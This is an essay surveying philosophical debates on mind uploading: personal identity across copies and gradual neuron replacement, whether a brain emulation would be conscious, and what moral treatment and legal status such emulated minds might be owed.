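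Defenders of psychological continuity often add a rule against branching, under which you survive as your psychological successor only if you have just one. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that this rule has strange consequences. A scan as harmless as an MRI would end your existence if someone used it to make an upload, because you would then have two successors. If Martians were copying your brain now, you would cease to exist without anyone noticing.

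The rule can be softened so that, when there are two candidates, the one with your body is you. Olson asks why the body should matter only when there is a second candidate. The need to avoid absurd results doesn't answer this. Such results are a reason to doubt a theory, but they don't explain why bodies matter in some cases and not in others.

Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argued in 2012 that an uploaded person would have to jump from brain to computer without crossing the space between, a motion they called "oddly discontinuous". Keith Wiley, a Carboncopies board member, and Koene quote the passage in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015). They reply that minds have no location and so never have to travel, and that a brain or a computer instantiates a mind as a printed book instantiates a novel. This answers the objection about motion,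 but a computer that can instantiate a mind once can do so twice, which raises the problem of BioDave and DigiDave again.

### Parfit's answer

Parfit thought that people were wrong to focus on identity. In one of his cases, surgeons put the two halves of a person's brain into different bodies, and both halves go on working well. The original person can't be identical to both of the resulting people, yet it seems wrong to treat this as ordinary death, since either half alone would have been enough for survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is a relation of psychological continuity, which he called Relation R and which one person can have to two successors.

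On this view, Dave has what matters in both BioDave and DigiDave, and he would still have it in DigiDave if the scan destroyed his brain. Walker notes that even Parfit admitted some residual doubt about whether he would survive teletransportation.

Koene takes a similar position. He and Wiley recommend thinking of identity as something that can split, leaving two descendants with equal claims to the original's identity. In his later article, Wiley argues that people who say "you would stay behind in your old body" have already decided which descendant counts as "you". This is a fair point, because DigiDave would report that the procedure had worked, and BioDave's disappointment shouldn't automatically outweigh that report.

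Walker reaches a compromise by distinguishing types from tokens. A page may contain the word "the" twenty times, which makes twenty tokens of one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives in every good copy. Walker thinks a person is likewise both a type and a token, and that in destructive uploading the token perishes while the type survives. But a person, unlike a play, might care which copy survives. In *Technoimmortalization*, a response to O'Connell's book, Tallis insists that anything replicable can't be the "unique, singular, irreplaceable" person he wants to preserve. This assumes what Walker disputes, but it does identify Walker's concession that the particular individual who enters the scanner doesn't survive.

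Ulrich gives a more hesitant answer in *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy*, an opinion piece on the Carboncopies website. He finds no logical argument against counting every copy as you. But he imagines a harmless scan that gives you a robotic twin, which goes off on a space adventure and keeps upgrading its body while you grow old at home. You had told yourself that the twin was you, but as death approaches you feel that you got the worse deal. Ulrich thinks we shouldn't dismiss this wish for some further continuity as prejudice, even though nobody has justified it.

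Parfit's answer also weakens the motive for uploading. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* contrasts his view, that identity consists only of psychological or physical patterns, with the intuitive view that it is a further fact beyond these patterns. It argues that uploading looks possible only on Parfit's view, but that personal survival matters in the way transhumanists suppose only on the intuitive one. This is a better paradox than O'Connell's because it sets the reasons for believing in uploading against the reasons for wanting it. Someone who mainly wants their projects and memories to continue can escape the paradox, but someone who simply doesn't want to die would find that much harder.

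### One neuron at a time

Many people who would refuse a destructive scan feel better about gradual replacement, a thought experiment in which neurons are swapped one at a time for artificial parts with the same function. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a version in which a robot surgeon replaces a few neurons at a time with a simulation until the skull is empty.

Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one month's operation kills Dave. If none does, Dave after 100 months is still Dave, by the same rule of logic that caused trouble for DigiDave. A critic could say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave fades away. But the matter in our brains gets replaced over the years, and few of us think this is slowly killing us.

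Chalmers then speeds up the process from months to hours, minutes and seconds, until all the neurons change at once. If Dave survives the slow version, it isn't obvious at what speed he would no longer survive.

Wiley and Koene extend this into an argument that either gradual replacement and scan-and-copy both preserve the person or neither does. They assume that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. Scan-and-copy differs from instantaneous replacement only in where the new brain is, and instantaneous replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. They see no reason why location or speed should affect whether the person survives. Even "gradual" replacement would be fast, since the devices would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days.

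Part of Wiley and Koene's argument is weak. They add up the tiny distances between each neuron and its replacement and get hundreds or thousands of kilometres, which makes a few metres across a room look trivial. But nothing in the brain moves that far. If everyone in a crowd takes one step forward, the crowd has moved only one step.

The more serious difficulty is that identical products can have different histories, and history often matters to identity. Olson points out that a perfect replica of the Rosetta Stone would still not be the Rosetta Stone. Wiley and Koene call differences superfluous if no measurement could detect them, but nobody could detect this one by examining the stones either. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages carry identity from the old system to the new. In gradual replacement, each new part joins a working brain that is already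 Dave's, while in scan-and-copy there is no such brain for the parts to join.

That seems a reasonable place to draw a line, but not a safe one. Wiley and Koene note that devices could also copy neurons in place without destroying them, so even this method could produce two minds claiming to be the same person. Corabi and Schneider agree that the two procedures raise the same problems but, unlike Koene, they are pessimistic about both. Chalmers is "reasonably confident" that a person would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards optimism about the destructive kind, but would hesitate before trying it.

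His preferred method may not be available. Today's brain mapping starts with dead, sliced tissue, and nobody has a device that can take over from a living neuron as he describes. Anyone who wants to be uploaded early will probably have to accept scan-and-copy.

### Betting on survival

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, sets the metaphysics aside and asks whether uploading would be a sensible gamble. His own worry is that the upload might not be conscious, but the reasoning applies equally to the risk that it might not be you. Let L be the value of continuing in your biological body, U the value of life as an upload, and p the probability that you survive the procedure. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet only when

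pU > L

Agar thinks that even 20 per cent doubt makes uploading irrational. With p at 0.8, however, the inequality holds whenever life as an upload is worth more than 1.25 times the alternative, a modest requirement for a process that might bring immortality. So his conclusion depends on his claim that the extra benefits are small. He expects medicine to offer very long, healthy lives before uploading becomes possible, and he doubts that people have many desires that only a vastly greater intelligence could satisfy. Such intelligence might even make them stop caring about their children. Kurzweil presumably wouldn't find this convincing. The philosopher Neil Levy has a more basic objection. According to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that the principle of rational choice behind the wager can't properly guide action.

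Agar allows an exception for people with terminal illnesses. They have so little to lose that L is close to zero, and even a small chance of survival could justify the attempt. People who arrange to have their brains preserved at death are in roughly the same position. Carboncopies addresses them in a podcast episode with Wiley, *Why WBE From Your Preserved Brain is Probably You*. Even if "probably" is too strong, preservation makes sense for them as long as the chance of survival is worth the cost and they would want to wake up in the future that follows.

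## Would an uploaded mind be conscious, and what would it be owed?

DigiDave could remember Dave's childhood and laugh at Dave's jokes, yet have no experiences. In that case, Dave would not survive uploading, and switching off the computer afterwards would probably wrong nobody. O'Connell doubts that an emulation could be everything a person is, for reasons concerning metaphor, the body and what people value in themselves.

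### O'Connell's three objections

Transhumanists see the mind as software or, in a phrase of O'Connell's quoted by The New Atlantis, "an application running on the platform of flesh". He cites a paper by the computer scientist John Daugman, who observed that people tend to describe themselves in terms of the dominant technology of their time. Ancient waterworks inspired the theory of the four humours, the bodily fluids that physicians thought governed health. Renaissance writers preferred clockwork, and Freud's unconscious, with its built-up pressures, resembles a steam engine. The computer is the latest such comparison.

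The history is a reason for caution, since the earlier comparisons must also have seemed natural, but it doesn't show that this one is false. People could compare the heart to a pump only once they had pumps, and the heart does pump. O'Connell seems to accept this. He told The Millions that we can only think about ourselves through metaphors, and that the computer is "as good as any". Uploading also requires only that a computer can reproduce whatever it is about the brain that produces experience, even if the brain is not itself a computer.

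O'Connell made his argument about the body to Tim Cannon of Grindhouse Wetware, a small company near Pittsburgh whose members implant electronic devices in themselves. Cannon complained of a "magic-in-the-meat mentality", the belief that whatever is natural to our bodies is more authentic. O'Connell replied that embodiment was irreducible, and gave the example of his love for his son, which he called "a mammalian phenomenon". In a passage that the Dublin Review of Books quotes, he describes holding the boy, feeling the slender bones of his shoulders, and "a quickening of the machinery of the heart". Cannon said he had such feelings too, but was not attached to any part of his body.

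O'Connell is probably right that much of this love consists of bodily sensation, which a brain emulated without a body would lack. But an emulation might include a simulated body. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* describes a digital person who puts a hand on a virtual stove, receives the signals a burning hand would send, cries out and pulls away. A simulated embrace could work the same way. So uploaders may need to model much more than the brain, but O'Connell's argument doesn't show that they must fail, nor does it establish whether anyone would feel the burn or the embrace.

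His remaining objection is about value. He told The Millions that if we measure ourselves by how well we compute, "we're always going to lose to machines in the end". This is a good argument against measuring people that way, because anyone who does has no reason to prefer a person to a faster processor. But it is irrelevant to whether an emulation could feel. Someone might also want to be uploaded because they enjoy being alive, without caring how well they compute.

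O'Connell returned to this worry in an April 2025 Irish Times column, *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI*. He repeats a story from the technologist Jaron Lanier about a lunch in Palo Alto with young AI scientists. They thought it unethical to have a "bio baby", because parents become committed to their child when they should be committed to the AI of the future. O'Connell had met people with similar ideas in 2014 and 2015, when even techno-optimists considered them eccentric. Lanier says such ideas are now very common in his circles. O'Connell also quotes Elon Musk's remark that humanity increasingly looks like a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the code that starts up a computer.

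One insider's impression and one post by Musk are weak evidence of how far the ideas have spread, though they show that some influential people now hold them. The column is also about machines replacing humanity, whereas uploaders hope to preserve particular people.

### The argument from fading experience

The best-known argument that an emulation would be conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. He again uses gradual replacement, but here to ask whether experience would continue, leaving aside whose it would be. The argument runs as follows:

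1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a silicon copy of your brain has no experience, even though its parts affect one another exactly as your neurons do.
2. Engineers could turn your brain into this copy one neuron at a time, using chips that respond to every input as the neurons did. Your behaviour would never change.
3. Since you are conscious and the copy isn't, your experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
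4. It is unlikely to vanish at a single step. One neuron would then be enough to switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.
5. If it fades, there will be a stage at which you see a basketball team's bright red shirts as a tepid pink and feel a throbbing headache as a twinge, while sincerely insisting that the red is vivid and the headache terrible.
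6. A rational person whose mind is working normally is unlikely to be so wrong about their own experience.
7. So the supposition is probably false, and the copy is conscious.

Chalmers says this is an argument from plausibility, not a proof. The philosopher John Searle imagined that the patient would notice the change. The patient would want to shout that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that this horrified thought has nowhere in the brain to occur, because the remaining neurons and the chips are all doing what they would have done anyway. This seems right, unless thoughts can occur independently of what the brain is doing.

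The sixth step is weaker. Some people with brain damage are blind and insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while the half-replaced patient's is not. But the philosopher Ned Block thinks this reply begs the question, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025). The reply counts the patient as healthy because the brain's organisation is intact, when the dispute is about whether intact organisation is enough.

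Mogensen himself challenges the choice between vanishing and fading. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether it still counts as brain activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, the patient never sees pale pink, but for a while there is no fact about whether they have the original vivid experience or none.

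This avoids Chalmers's conclusion, but it requires Mogensen to assume that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, an idea many philosophers find unintelligible. He also has to assume that the parts of an experience depend on the whole, so that replacing all the visual neurons wouldn't leave a person who could hear but not see.

Chalmers's view has strange consequences. By the same reasoning, a large population would be conscious if its members signalled to one another as neurons do, and so would a system in which a single clerk kept track of every neuron on paper. He replies that consciousness in a mass of neurons is no less surprising. Neither side's position is comfortable, but his argument means that anyone who denies that a perfect functional copy would be conscious needs to explain what happens to consciousness as the neurons are gradually replaced.

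### Does consciousness need living tissue?

Chalmers's conclusion applies only if a copy with the same organisation is possible. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks such a copy can't be made, at least in silicon. Engineers designed computers so that the same software could run on different hardware. Brains evolved under no such constraint, and it may be impossible to separate what brain tissue does from what it is. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear away the waste products of their own metabolism. Seth argues that a perfect silicon substitute for these neurons would need a silicon metabolism, so the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle".

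The example doesn't quite show this. A chip that replaced the neuron would have to fire whenever the neuron would have fired, so its designers would need to model how the waste builds up, but the chip wouldn't have to produce any waste. Chalmers also anticipated the objection. He says that if silicon can't do what neurons do, his principle would still be true but wouldn't apply to silicon. In that case, the principle wouldn't help anyone hoping to be uploaded.

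Seth also suggests why life might matter. On his account, the brain predicts the causes of the signals it receives, including those from inside the body. Its predictions about the body help it keep variables such as heart rate and blood oxygen within safe limits. He thinks emotions and moods involve these predictions, which is why they feel good or bad. Staying alive also involves the metabolism of every cell, so consciousness may depend on metabolism too. This gives O'Connell's intuition about his son a possible mechanism. A simulated body, then, might not make an uploaded mind conscious, because nothing in it would be alive.

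Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that he holds a minority view. He points out that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But all those creatures also evolved on Earth, and few people would make that a requirement for consciousness.

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in their reply *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, ask how anyone could test such a view. If living tissue matters because of what it is made of, regardless of what it does, a patient with a chip that did the same job as lost tissue would still behave normally and insist on being conscious, and no experiment could show that the patient was wrong. Researchers have already produced simple visual experiences in a blind patient by implanting electrodes in the visual cortex, and they know this only because the patient said so. If tissue instead matters because it lets the brain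 process information in some special way, scientists can look for that ability and test whether consciousness depends on it.

This is a fair demand of a scientific theory, but Klatzmann and Doerig accept that an untestable view could still be true. The problem also affects functionalists. If the patient would say the same thing with or without experience, the patient's word can't confirm that the chip has preserved experience.

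### Simulated fire

A simulated fire doesn't burn anything, and Seth notes that simulating a hailstorm doesn't produce hail inside the computers of Britain's weather service, so why would a simulated brain produce experience? In Carboncopies' opinion piece *How a Simulation of a Person's Mind Can Still Think*, Ulrich answers that simulations can have effects outside the computer. A simulated fire could use acid to burn wood and infrared lamps to give off heat, and a simulated mind could recognise a face and decide whether to let the person in. He adds that if consciousness is an arrangement of electrical spikes, transistors could produce the same arrangement.

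This isn't very convincing. In the first example, it is the acid that burns the wood. Recognising faces is something a machine does, but the objection was about what it feels. The claim about spikes assumes much of what the critics deny. It might not help anyway, because an ordinary computer can represent a spike as a number without its transistors firing in the brain's pattern.

A better answer is that simulating some things produces them. Klatzmann and Doerig give the example of addition, which is real whether a brain does it with neurons or a calculator does it without them. Seth agrees that a simulation can be the real thing when the thing is itself a computation. We don't know whether consciousness is more like addition or fire in this respect, so the objection can't settle the matter.

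Seth adds that uploaders are close to contradicting themselves, because if an emulation has to include very fine biological detail, that suggests something other than computation matters. But uploaders might need the detail only to reproduce the neurons' behaviour, just as forecasters need a lot of data about the air to predict rain.

Expert opinion leans towards the functionalists. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. The respondents' median estimate was 90 per cent that computer systems with experience are possible in principle, and they considered brain simulations the most likely kind to have it. As Caviola and Saad acknowledge, the survey probably attracted too many people who already take digital minds seriously. Even a much lower probability, though, would raise moral questions.

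### Moral status under uncertainty

The capacity to feel matters morally because things can go well or badly for a creature that has it. Pinching a mouse's tail harms the mouse, whereas a thermostat can't be harmed. Most discussions of moral status, or whether something counts morally for its own sake, therefore start from consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that this is too narrow, and that AI systems could have moral status even without any experiences. Most experts in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that a computer system without experiences could have welfare.

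Others would deny moral status to any machine. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that only living systems can be subjects. An organism builds itself and has an inherent drive to survive, whereas computer hardware has no interest in whether a program keeps running. The paper rejects the idea that training an AI amounts to growing it. An emulation would be a harder case, because the original person did grow and the emulation would copy that person's fear of death. We could dismiss the copied fear as mere calculation only if we were confident of the biological view, and even Seth isn't. He concludes that nobody should try to create conscious AI, because of the suffering it might bring, but he also warns against giving rights to machines that only seem conscious.

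*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg explained that we should assume an emulated animal may feel whatever the real one feels. Researchers could give it virtual painkillers or leave out its pain systems. He became interested in the question when he switched off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he stepped on, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about.

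The principle may already apply to the simulated fly announced by Eon Systems, which Sandberg advises. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote after the announcement, "We don't know what its experience is - nobody does," and added that the company took the possibility seriously. His wording suggests that the fly has some experience, for which he has little evidence. Chalmers's argument doesn't support him, because it covers only copies that preserve the brain's fine organisation, and Eon's crude model doesn't. But if the company does take the possibility seriously, it should decide how to treat the fly before it emulates a mouse, its next aim.

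### Faulty minds, copies and consent

The first human emulations would probably be faulty. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". It might be wrong to switch them off, and it isn't clear whether researchers could store them while they tried to make a better version. A partial emulation might also be able to feel pain but not to report it.

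In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine how a company might treat such a mind after building Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers, in 2080. At first she is barely coherent, and later her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. To make her safe and useful, engineers erase her memories, trick her into thinking she has escaped, and make her anxious whenever she has unwelcome thoughts. They find that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. One stage of testing takes less than two years but lasts about 10 million years for her.

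Bradley and Saad identify ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma, including destroying copies of her, making her suffer and exploiting her labour. They think a being deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has moral status, so they don't need to prove that Emma is conscious. Even if Emma said she was happy to work for nothing, that wouldn't excuse the company, because it shaped her attitudes by deception and brainwashing.

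An uploaded individual would be in a somewhat better position, because they would remember agreeing to the scan. But if the upload is a new person, somebody else gave that consent. Agreeing to a scan also doesn't mean agreeing to everything an owner might do with the result.

Sandberg hopes we could learn something by asking a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. Its answer would be worth hearing, but an accurate emulation of a conscious person would say it was conscious whether or not it felt anything. A respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, similarly says that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast for uploading would be enthusiastic too. A denial could be just as misleading. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that developers might train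 AI systems to deny that they are sentient or to say they prefer servitude, and an emulation's owner could edit it to do the same.

Copying would also disrupt laws that assume each person exists only once. Sandberg asks whether a contract or a marriage would bind every copy, and whether all of them would be guilty of a crime the original committed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if every copy could vote, most political power would go to whoever copied themselves fastest.

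Deletion is harder to judge. Sandberg suggests that an emulation restored from a backup would suffer only a "partial death", losing its memories since the backup was made. But some supporters of emulation think that each copy immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting one would kill someone. The difference matters if an emulation volunteers for a painful and lethal experiment on the understanding that a backup will replace it. The volunteer would still have felt the pain even though the backup wouldn't remember it.

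Many of these dangers depend on who controls the machines. Parkinson-Bennett asks in Dublin Review of Books who would own uploaded minds, and whether we would have to rent space on a hard disk. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected companies to lead the development of digital minds. Gizmodo's report on Sandberg's work also raises the risks of bootleg copies and disputes over who owns a brain scan, and the question of whether an emulation would have a right to run in real time. If it had no such right, its owner could save money by running it too slowly to hold a conversation with its family. Unlike an unhappy tenant, an emulation could leave only if someone let it transfer to another machine.
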